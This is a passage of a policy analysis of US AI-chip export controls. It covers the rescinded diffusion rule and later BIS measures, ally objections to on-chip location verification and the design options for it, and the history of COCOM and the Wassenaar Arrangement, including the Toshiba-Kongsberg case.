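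In return, BIS required operators to meet security terms based on FedRAMP High, a demanding US standard for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. Among other things, an operator had to:

- have an accredited outside assessor certify its security every year
- keep guards on patrol at all hours, or have intrusion sensors that brought a response within 15 minutes
- install software and hardware that could detect and defeat tampering
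- track chips in transit and report any theft or loss within 30 days
- tell BIS twice a year how many chips of each type it had at each site, and how many it had lost, moved or resold
- stop depending on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies

None of these terms required on-chip location verification. BIS would have relied on the operator's inventory and its own right to audit the records and buildings.

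Suppose a Dutch cloud company wants to put 20,000 H100s in Osaka. Japan and the Netherlands are both in the top group, so the company needs no licence. It signs a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without BIS's permission. The order is larger than about 16,000 H100s, so the seller has to send BIS a copy of the certificate.

The company then plans an identical data centre in Warsaw. If it applies for an ordinary licence, its chips will use up 40 percent of Poland's cap. Universal status would avoid that, but an operator could keep no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the top group:

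20,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 286,000 chips

The Dutch company would have to own about 286,000 H100s worldwide before it could put 20,000 in Warsaw. Its data centre in Osaka would also have to meet the full security standard, which had not applied to it before. Very few companies were large enough to make much use of universal status, and SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* names Microsoft, Google and Amazon as the American firms that stood to gain. The Dutch company could instead apply for national status in Poland. A Polish competitor could apply only for national status, and only after its government had signed an arrangement with the United States.

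### A rank, not a matching rule

The rule did not require the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan to change their laws. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that the 18 partners had "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American interests. But matching controls can't have been the main test, because the rule ranked South Korea and Taiwan above Poland. Six weeks earlier, BIS had exempted Poland from its new rules on chipmaking equipment, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Those two probably owed their rank more to their place in the supply chain than to their export controls.

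Under the rule, the government of a middle-group country could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of governments that had given such assurances was still empty in July 2025. This is weak evidence that countries disliked the offer, because they had only four months to negotiate before the new administration announced it was dropping the rule.

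The reward for signing was also limited, since a country that signed would still have had a cap, while Belgium had none. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the most advanced AI, however well its companies behaved. Access therefore depended more on nationality than on security.

### Objections and the defence

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government also complained.

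The rule divided the EU's single market, since a German company that had bought accelerators under the top-group exemption would have needed BIS's permission to send them to its own branch in Poland. The caps could also have obstructed the Commission's plans, announced in February 2025, for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed about twice as many chips as the country's cap allowed, unless its operator had trusted status.

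Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, describes Nvidia as the most notable corporate critic. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but some independent analysts also saw practical problems. Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that global companies would need redundant systems for different regions, which meant "extra money", more vendors and more complexity.

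Biden administration officials defended the rule in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and close allies while spreading American AI abroad. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said it took account of allies' wish to share the benefits. The White House added that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. That may well be true, but the claim is about orders rather than chips, and a few very large buyers account for much of the world's AI computing power.

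Country caps are easier to defend as a safeguard against smuggling. Even if BIS had missed a suspected shell company like Megaspeed, a cap on Singapore would have limited how many chips could be smuggled through the country.

### The rescission and what followed

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Kharon, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

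Replacing the diffusion rule took a long time. BIS sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the old rule was meanwhile still in the federal code, and companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. BIS removed most of the old rule on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

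The United States now has no general licence requirement for AI chips going to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. It does restrict some buyers and uses there:

- A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023 and says BIS confirmed it in May 2026.
- A data centre anywhere needs a licence for its chips if it will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 H100s.

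According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also kept the diffusion rule's expansion of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which now covers products going anywhere in the world. The October 2023 version covered only certain destinations. A South Korean accelerator that meets the production test is therefore already under US jurisdiction when a Dutch data centre buys it, even though the sale needs no licence. BIS would not have to write a new destination test to require location verification on that accelerator.

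BIS also still ranks countries. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in US export controls. BIS can therefore restrict an ally's access if the ally does not enforce the rule.

Elsewhere, the United States has moved from ranking countries in tiers to making individual arrangements. In July 2026 BIS let government agencies in the United Arab Emirates, two Emirati technology companies and eight American ones receive AI chips there without a licence. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* lists the Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, whose permission expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The published list sets no technical condition such as location verification. BIS seems to be relying on its choice of buyers instead, and on the expiry date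 to keep G42 and Core42 cooperative.

The licences for H200-class chips that BIS opened to Chinese buyers in January 2026 carry more explicit terms. According to the rule in the Federal Register, sellers may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as they sell for use in the United States, and buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. The packages must include security measures, but the program does not replace export licences. None of these arrangements gives an ally easier access in return for using chips whose location can be verified.

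### Could location checks replace nationality?

A buyer's nationality only roughly predicts whether a chip will be smuggled. The alleged schemes involving Super Micro and Greg Lui both ran through businesses in California, and most buyers in Malaysia are presumably honest. A location check tests the chip itself, so an honest Malaysian company could show that its accelerators had not left the country, regardless of how BIS viewed its government.

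But the diffusion rule used nationality for several purposes besides preventing smuggling. A location check cannot show who owns a data centre, who rents its chips or whether its staff protect the models stored there. It also could not serve Sullivan's aim of keeping the most advanced training in allied countries, since a chip in a permitted Polish data centre would pass the check. BIS could reasonably use location checks to relax caps or licences that exist because of diversion, but it would still need rules on ownership and remote access.

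Whether governments would accept the exchange depends on what they have now. Malaysia would gain a lot, because its companies have needed licences since November and location checks might let them avoid the wait for one. Poland would have gained under the diffusion rule, but has less reason to agree now that its cap is gone. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would gain least, since their companies can already buy accelerators for use at home without a licence. A location check would be a new burden for them, unless the United States first threatened to take that access away.

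The November rule leaves the United States something to offer these four allies. Companies with American parents can receive AI chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil without a licence, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Japanese or Dutch cloud company building in the same countries needs a licence. BIS could extend the exemption to allied companies whose chips respond to location pings, which would give them equal treatment in a growing market and give BIS better evidence than a company's address. The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to recommend easing exports in this way.

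Allies would also want to know how long the offer would last. BIS published the diffusion rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May. A company that had spent those months preparing its data centres for universal status would have received nothing for the expense. Firmware for location checks would cost much less than guards and annual audits, but a government asked to write the requirement into law would still have good reason to want a binding agreement that guarantees the reward.

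## Sovereignty and surveillance objections to US-controlled chip features

Even with a guaranteed reward, an ally might refuse to let accelerators in its own data centres report to an American server. Critics often call this a matter of sovereignty, but they have four different worries:

- Exposure: a foreign government learns where a country's computing power is and who uses it.
- Expansion: a channel built for location later carries other commands, such as an order to shut down.
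- Weakness: the feature gives hackers a new way in.
- Control: a foreign agency gains a say over domestic infrastructure.

### Who has objected

The governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do not appear to have objected publicly to location verification. Their known complaints are about other measures. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying Politico. Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, was talking about chipmaking equipment when he said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (Nam, 2026) reports South Korean worries about equipment controls and chipmakers' dealings with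 Nvidia.

Some writers attribute fears about chip features to allies or other groups without quoting an official. CSIS mentions resistance from stakeholders worried about global trust and "institutional overreach", but does not name them. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman suggests that European defence ministers have reason to fear remote shutdown. This may be a fair guess, but it is not a government position, and it draws on a former official's account of military intelligence that passes through the United States.

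European data-protection authorities also appear to have said nothing about these features. EU privacy law protects information about people, so it would rarely cover the location of a server rack, though it could cover a named customer. The EU's Data Act may matter more because it requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with EU or national law.

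This silence is weak evidence of consent, because Commerce has not yet proposed a rule. The EU's general policy gives some idea of what an objection might look like. A document published by the Council of the EU defines the aim of technological sovereignty as preserving "Europe's ability to choose its own path" and keeping critical digital infrastructure secure.

The clearest official complaint comes from a rival, China. Its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over concerns that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and shutdown technology. China had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, and a remark by unnamed experts does not show that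 the H20 contains such a function.

### What a ping gives away

Whoever runs a landmark server learns which chip answered, when it answered and roughly how far away it was. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres. CSET's best case is about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to place a chip near Amsterdam, but not in a particular building:

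area of the circle = π × 32² ≈ 3,200 km²

An allied government could reasonably call location checks surveillance of its AI industry. Each chip has its own key, so the server's operator can count the chips that reply from a country and estimate the country's computing power, even though the replies do not contain the customer's name or data, or identify the program the chip is running. Repeated pings also show when chips break down or move. IAPS lists finding large clusters that might be training AI models among the possible uses of location checks.

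To find out who uses the chips, American officials would have to combine the pings with a customer list, such as the record the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep. A commentary in Tech Policy Press treats the fact that a chip's location doesn't identify its user as a flaw in enforcement, but this also limits what a ping exposes.

Finding out what the chips are doing would require more data, some of which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already collects. The tool runs on the customer's servers and, according to Nvidia, measures each chip's activity level, power use and errors. Thousands of chips running near full power for weeks would suggest a large training run but would not show what the model was for.

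On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It gave no start date and did not say whether BIS would also see the tool's other measurements. Nvidia's requirement could therefore expose considerably more about a Dutch neocloud than a ping that only checks location. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2 percent of what Nvidia will ship this year.

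Refusing pings, which measure message delay, might not protect a data centre's privacy, since the main alternative is on-site inspection. IAPS classes delay-based checks as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive".

### From location reports to remote shutdown

Nothing in a ping can tell the chip to stop. To make remote shutdown possible, the designer would have to add:

- firmware that slows or disables the chip on command, or after several failed checks
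- a key that authorizes the command, so that a stranger cannot send it
- protection against an owner who removes the firmware or blocks the messages

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips' locations over mobile networks, also distinguishes between reporting a chip's location and enforcing a regional limit. It says existing landmark schemes only report whether a chip is inside or outside its region, and it adds separate hardware to enforce the limit.

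Designers could also build a cruder geofence in software. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify, or reduce its communication with other chips. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggests including authenticated distance measurements in a chip's start-up process. If the chip refused to start after a bad measurement, the location check would act as a geofence.

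A firmware update is a more likely route to a kill switch than the ping channel. Nvidia's accelerators accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company can already add functions that buyers cannot, and American law could require it to do so. The current bill does not require a kill switch, but the original version would have required a study of ways to alter stolen chips, and Foster plans a 2027 bill on operating licences. The worry about expansion is therefore mostly a prediction about American politics, and inspecting today's code cannot settle it.

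Days after the Chinese summons, Nvidia publicly rejected such controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It defended optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but the distinction between reporting and shutdown is sound. The argument about choice is now weaker. In December 2025, Nvidia described its monitoring software as opt-in and installed by the customer, but less than a year later it decided to make the software compulsory for some foreign companies. The software still cannot change a chip's settings, but an ally that worries about optional features becoming mandatory now has an example.

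### A new way in for hackers

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, argued against the original bill on security grounds in 2025. He argues that hackers could steal location data about chips in military and other sensitive systems, or use the mechanism to disable the chips. If a hospital's systems had no backup, a shutdown could cost lives. Old chips might also keep their flaws long after designers had fixed them in newer chips.

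Hackers could realistically steal the location data that an ordinary ping collects. They would only have to attack the server that stores the replies, not any chip, and a central server would hold the rough locations of many countries' accelerators. Mass shutdown is less realistic without a kill switch. A flaw in the ping software might give a hacker access to the computer that runs it, but so might a flaw in any other monitoring program.

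A hacker could also delay replies to make honest data centres look suspicious. If audits were not an option, a data centre with no outside connection would have to open one to answer pings, making it less secure.

Both O'Grady and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. O'Grady wrongly writes that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. The episode better illustrates the risk of smugglers evading a location check than the risk of hackers abusing one.

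The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that Clipper was built to read private communications and used secret algorithms, whereas ping software could not read a chip's workload. This answers the comparison to Clipper on privacy, but ping software could still contain security flaws.

### A say over domestic infrastructure

A ping gives BIS no new legal power over a foreign data centre. BIS can already refuse it licences or put it on the Entity List. But someone has to decide how slow a reply counts as a failure, how long the owner has to repair a fault and what happens afterwards. If BIS makes those decisions alone, a Dutch cloud company could face an American investigation because of a damaged cable. A chip that needed regular American permission to keep working would go much further and give BIS direct control.

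The sovereignty objection would remain even if nobody spied on the chips or hacked them. A better design can address only part of it, because anyone who buys American accelerators depends on the United States for replacements and updates, even if the chips are never pinged. The Dutch government makes a similar complaint about equipment controls.

### Designs that could reassure allies

The rules for running the servers, sharing the data and signing the firmware are political choices as much as technical ones. Each design below addresses only some of the objections.

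| Design | Exposure | Expansion | Weakness | Control | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified third party runs the servers | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met, if allies help certify it | Low |
| Host state runs the servers | Mostly met | Not met | Partly met | Mostly met | High if the host is unreliable |
| Answers limited to "inside" or "outside" | Mostly met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Moderate |
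| Published code | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Low |
| Shared control of firmware keys | Not met | Mostly met | Mixed | Partly met | Low to moderate |

#### Who runs the servers

Under CSET's proposal, a BIS-certified company would run both the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, which would avoid the conflict of interest Nvidia would face in reporting its own customers. This is sensible, but it would do less to reassure the Dutch government, because a company that needs BIS's approval to stay in business has good reason to give BIS whatever it asks for. The Netherlands would have more confidence in the operator if the Dutch government could also withdraw the certificate. Certification would take time to arrange because, as IAPS notes, BIS has no system for accrediting export auditors.

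If the host state ran the servers, detailed records could stay in the country. A nearby server can also measure location much more precisely, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, so Dutch officials could have better data than BIS while passing on less of it. But a dishonest operator could report a shorter delay than the server measured, making a distant chip look close. The United States might accept that risk in the Netherlands but would be much less willing to do so in a country whose officials had protected smugglers.

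#### How much the answer contains

The server could keep its measurements private and tell BIS only whether a chip was in the permitted area. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which proposes a secure device for accelerators, describes a version that gives away even less:

1. The device contacts a trusted landmark without identifying itself.
2. It times the reply and works out its own maximum distance.
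3. It sends a verifiable statement that it is in an allowable area, without giving the distance.

The method does not reveal to the landmark which device sent the request. But it relies on accurate measurements from a device in the owner's possession, so that device needs strong protection against tampering.

IAPS distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere in the world and proving that it is not in a restricted country. The bill aims to prevent smuggling, which requires only the proof. If a server in Rotterdam gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. No country under a US arms embargo has territory that close, though the Russian territory of Kaliningrad is only slightly farther away.

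However, investigators who received only the answer "inside" would lose some clues. They would not see a chip's usual reply time rise from 4 to 9 milliseconds, which might mean that the chip had moved to another city or that the network had changed. If each answer still carried the chip's own signature, the recipient could also count the chips, so BIS should receive a total for the whole data centre instead of individual answers.

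#### Code and keys

Nvidia describes the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers as read-only and has published its code, so customers can check what data it collects. The published code does not let them inspect the chip's firmware or Nvidia's own servers, and they would still have to confirm that the program they install matches it. Smugglers could read the code too, but the check should remain secure as long as the chips' keys stay secret. Independent testing could cover some parts that Nvidia keeps private.

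Nvidia's control of the keys is harder for an ally to accept. In Fleet Intelligence, the certificates behind each chip's signature trace back to Nvidia, and Nvidia runs the server that determines whether the chip passes its integrity check. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100.

Governments should not share the private keys inside the chips, because anyone who copied one could impersonate that chip. They could share control of the key that approves new firmware. If an accelerator accepted only updates signed by at least three of the five chip-producing states, the United States could not add a kill switch alone, but three states could impose one on the other two. If all five had to sign, any one of them could block a kill switch, but could also delay an urgent security fix. Nvidia would understandably be reluctant to let five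 governments decide when it could repair its products.

### A Dutch data centre with a Dutch operator

Suppose the 20,000 accelerators in a Rotterdam data centre report to a Dutch company that both BIS and the Dutch government have certified. The company pings every chip each hour from a server in the Netherlands, and a reply within 10 milliseconds counts as a pass. If a chip doesn't reply, the data centre has a week to repair it. If it still doesn't reply after that, the company sends Dutch customs and BIS the chip's serial number and the time of its last reply.

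Suppose faults cause 2 percent of 20,000 chips, or 400, to stop responding in a month, and 95 percent of those respond again within a week. BIS would hear about the remaining 20 and receive no pings from the other 19,980. Dutch officials would make the first inquiries, and the company would send BIS no data on how heavily the chips were used.

The drawback is the delay, since a smuggler could fly a rack to China well before the week was over. The company could reduce this risk by treating faults and removals differently, for example by sending an alert within a day if all 72 chips in a rack went silent together.

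BIS would also want to know that the Dutch company was not hiding failures. It could choose 300 chips at random and time their replies from its own server in London. If the company had concealed the loss of 288 chips that no longer answered, the chance of missing all of them would be small:

(1 − 288 ÷ 20,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 percent

BIS would learn the rough location of 300 chips, which it could probably have guessed from Nvidia's sales records.

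This arrangement fits the June 2026 text of the bill fairly well, since Commerce could require a report once a company has had reasonable time to repair a fault. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a narrower arrangement, in which companies notify the government only after they confirm diversion. That would expose less information, but BIS might hear nothing while a company was still looking for the cause.

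The Dutch operator would largely address the concern about exposure, provided that Commerce did not use its other powers to demand the location and user of every chip. The Netherlands would need a written commitment from Commerce not to do so. The operator would also give Dutch officials more control over the early stages of a case. It would not prevent remote shutdown, because Nvidia would still sign the firmware, and it would not stop BIS from cutting the data centre off from new chips.

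Malaysia and Singapore would probably ask for the same terms. The United States has more reason to doubt an operator in a country where many chips have disappeared, but a random sample of 300 would test a Malaysian company's reports just as well as a Dutch one's.

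## COCOM, Wassenaar and the limits of consensus

Exporting states could more easily offer other countries terms like those of the Dutch arrangement if they first agreed on the terms among themselves. Western governments have created two bodies for agreeing on controls over dual-use technology. COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still operates. Both bodies gave every member a veto, which could block a sale under COCOM but can block a control under Wassenaar.

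### A committee without a treaty

In November 1949, the United States and several western European governments informally agreed to set up COCOM, which began work the following January. It had no treaty or charter, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Its secretariat of about 30 people worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. COCOM eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. This included the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

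The informality suited European governments. France and Italy had large communist parties that would have attacked any open commitment to an American embargo, and without a treaty their parliaments had nothing to ratify.

COCOM kept three lists, covering nuclear items, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. The lists were confidential, but member governments published national versions so that exporters knew what they could sell. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the French government had to ask COCOM for an exception. Delegates from the other members examined the request, and any one of them could block it.

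COCOM could not enforce its decisions. It had no inspectors or courts, so each government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted violations under its own law. A government that ignored an objection broke a political promise, and the other members could only complain or retaliate.

### Why the allies stayed

Scholars disagree about how far the United States forced its allies to take part. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) attributes much of their participation to American pressure. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that knowingly sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Michael Mastanduno disputes this account in *Economic Containment* (1992), arguing that the allies largely shared the American fear of the Soviet Union, especially after the Korean War began, and that they bargained over the lists.

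American presidents used the Battle Act's waiver and did not cut off aid, though the threat of a cutoff may still have worked. But COCOM outlasted the main American aid programmes in Europe by decades, so pressure over aid cannot be the whole explanation.

The allies also won concessions. In August 1954, after Winston Churchill pressed for more trade with the Soviet bloc, COCOM cut its lists sharply. It kept stricter controls on China until May 1957, when Britain announced that it would no longer apply them. Other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo. COCOM could not force a determined exporter to follow a rule, but it survived the dispute because its members still wanted the rest of the controls.

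The United States also strained relations with its allies. During the 1970s it asked for more exceptions than any other member, which made its allies suspect that it enforced the rules most strictly when its own companies had little to lose. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it began opposing exceptions for the Soviet Union. A Dutch official could make a similar complaint now, since the United States allows some licensed H200 sales to China while Congress presses for tighter limits on ASML.

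### Toshiba and Kongsberg

COCOM's best-known failure involved two companies from loyal member states. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the machines' computer controllers.

The machines could move their cutting tools along nine axes, which made them suitable for shaping large ship propellers. A more precisely shaped propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to detect. COCOM rules barred the sale of machines that could control more than two axes at once. The companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment, and both governments allowed the exports. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983, and Toshiba Machine later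 sold the Soviet Union four smaller ones.

Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, wrote to COCOM about the sale in December 1985. No customs officer or inspector had discovered it. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denials and took no action. American officials gathered more evidence and kept raising the case. In 1987, investigations in Japan and Norway confirmed the sales.

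Two Toshiba Machine employees received suspended prison sentences, and a Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, roughly $16,000. Japan also barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year. The parent company's chairman and president resigned. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

Congress then imposed its own penalties in a 1988 trade law, which banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, with some exceptions, and barred both parent companies from most US government contracts. The law also let the president punish other foreign companies that seriously broke COCOM rules. Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for such violations from three years to five and hired more export-control staff. Norway passed a new export-control law. In January 1988, COCOM's members agreed to enforce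 their controls more strictly and shorten the lists.

The military damage is harder to establish. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but Soviet designers had been reducing noise before the machines arrived. Soviet spies had also learned from the US Navy how easily it could track Soviet submarines. Norwegian police found signs that companies in other COCOM countries had made similar sales, so Toshiba and Kongsberg may not have been the only sources of help.

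The case is a warning about the Chip Security Act's attestation option, because the companies' paperwork looked acceptable and was false. Pings would not have solved the problem, because the Soviet Union was the declared destination and a country-level location check would have passed. The companies had lied about what the machines could do, and only an insider or someone who examined the equipment could have exposed that. COCOM's weakness was the slow national investigation that followed the tip, and an allied chip rule would share it if a government were reluctant to investigate one of its own large companies.

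### Why COCOM closed

COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In 1990 it began helping eastern European governments build their own export controls, and in 1992 it created a forum of 42 countries for relaxing its restrictions. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology. It would have been awkward for COCOM to keep treating Russia as its main target while its members were trying to bring Russia into their markets.

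The 17 members decided on November 16, 1993 to end COCOM because its "East-West focus was no longer the appropriate basis for export controls", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's history. COCOM closed on March 31, 1994. Its members kept using its lists as a basis for national controls while they negotiated a replacement. In September 1995, they admitted Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to the talks.

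### The same veto with a different default

The new body took its name from the Dutch town where governments agreed to create it in December 1995. Its founding text, reproduced in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), seems to give up much of COCOM's approach. It says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and that each state has sole responsibility for allowing or refusing a sale.

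| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | 1950–1994 | Since 1996 |
| Members | 17 by the end | 42, including Russia |
| Target | Communist states | No named state |
| Control lists | Confidential | Public |
| Adding an item to a list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a listed item | One objection could block an exception | The exporting state decides |
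| Enforcement | National | National |
| Chip-producing states in this comparison | United States, Netherlands, Japan | United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |

Wassenaar's founding text requires consensus for all decisions, so any member can veto changes to the lists. NTI is wrong to write that members have no such veto. The veto over other members' sales ended with COCOM.

Wassenaar adds a technology to its control list only if every member agrees, so consensus favours the member that least wants a control. COCOM also needed unanimity to add items, but its members mostly shared the same adversary. Once COCOM had listed an item, disagreement about it usually left the embargo in place, which favoured the most cautious member.

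Wassenaar also only mildly discourages states from undercutting one another. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to let a company sell an item on one of Wassenaar's sensitive lists to a customer outside the group. If South Korea approves essentially the same sale within three years, it must tell the other members within 60 days of its approval, but it does not have to cancel the sale. Members also report many of their refusals to each other, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

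Even the duty to control listed items has exceptions. A footnote to the founding text records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a "reference list" that helps them choose what to control.

Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It produces the kind of industrial goods that the membership criteria mention, but the arrangement admits only states, most members do not recognize Taiwan as one, and any member could block its application. Taiwan would therefore have no vote on a Wassenaar rule about AI chips, although it makes most of the world's supply.

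### A year in the life of a proposal

Suppose the Dutch government wanted Wassenaar to list AI chips that meet the EU's performance threshold. Its proposal would go through roughly these steps:

1. The Netherlands sends the technical text to the other members, normally early in the year.
2. The Experts Group, where officials and technical specialists discuss the lists, debates the definition and the threshold over several meetings. If one government keeps objecting, the group has no agreed text to recommend.
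3. The plenary, the annual meeting of all members, takes the final decision, usually in December. A government that stayed quiet among the experts can still object here.
4. If everyone agrees, each member changes its own law. Some may take years or do it badly.

The criteria for listing an item give objectors many respectable arguments. The item has to be important for developing, producing or improving military capabilities. Members should also consider whether it is available from non-members, whether they can control its export effectively and whether they can define it clearly. AI chips mostly serve commercial customers. Taiwan and China, neither of them a member, manufacture them, and smugglers have already moved them in large numbers. A supporter could answer each of these points, but a government that opposed the control for political reasons could still cite them to avoid admitting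 its motive.

*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), an Oxford thesis based partly on interviews with officials, found that computers and thermal-imaging sensors were especially difficult to classify. Evans argues that the difficulty was not only technical, because how a list defines a technology depends heavily on the relationships between the people and institutions that use the list, and on whether officials see the technology mainly as a danger to control or a product to sell.

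Adding a technology to the Wassenaar control list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024). A proposal submitted in early 2027 might therefore not pass until the end of 2029, and writing it into national law could take longer. By then designers would probably have replaced the chips that prompted the proposal.

The number of members also matters. Imagine that each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal and that they all decide independently:

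chance that 17 members all agree = 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 42 percent

chance that 42 members all agree = 0.95⁴² ≈ 12 percent

Governments do not decide independently. EU states, for example, coordinate their positions, so the second figure understates the chance of agreement. But the calculation shows why a large consensus body can often fail to agree even when nearly all its members cooperate.

A control agreed under Wassenaar can still fail when a member tries to implement it at home. In December 2013 the members agreed to control certain hacking and internet surveillance tools. When BIS proposed implementing rules in May 2015, security researchers and companies protested that the rules would restrict ordinary defensive work. In March 2016 the US government accepted that it needed to renegotiate a control it had already agreed to. A location-verification standard could have the same problem if diplomats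 settled the wording before engineers had tested it.

### What has failed since 2022

Wassenaar has rejected several major additions to its lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to a 2026 paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). These included some of the most important proposals for controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and industrial 3D printing. Individual states and the EU have since adopted controls in all three areas.

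Less is known about who blocked what, because members keep their deliberations confidential. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter on events in 2023, says that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on some quantum technologies, citing a public remark by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS. It also reports that the Netherlands planned to propose its new controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, though the Dutch trade minister warned that Russia might block the proposal and that consensus was unlikely. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI's summary of developments in 2025, attributes the failure of several additions directly to a Russian veto.

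This is good evidence that Russia has used its veto, though most of it comes from Russia's opponents or from researchers who could not attend the meetings. Confidentiality may also make Russia look like a bigger obstacle than it is. A government that privately disliked a proposal did not need to say so once Russia had objected.

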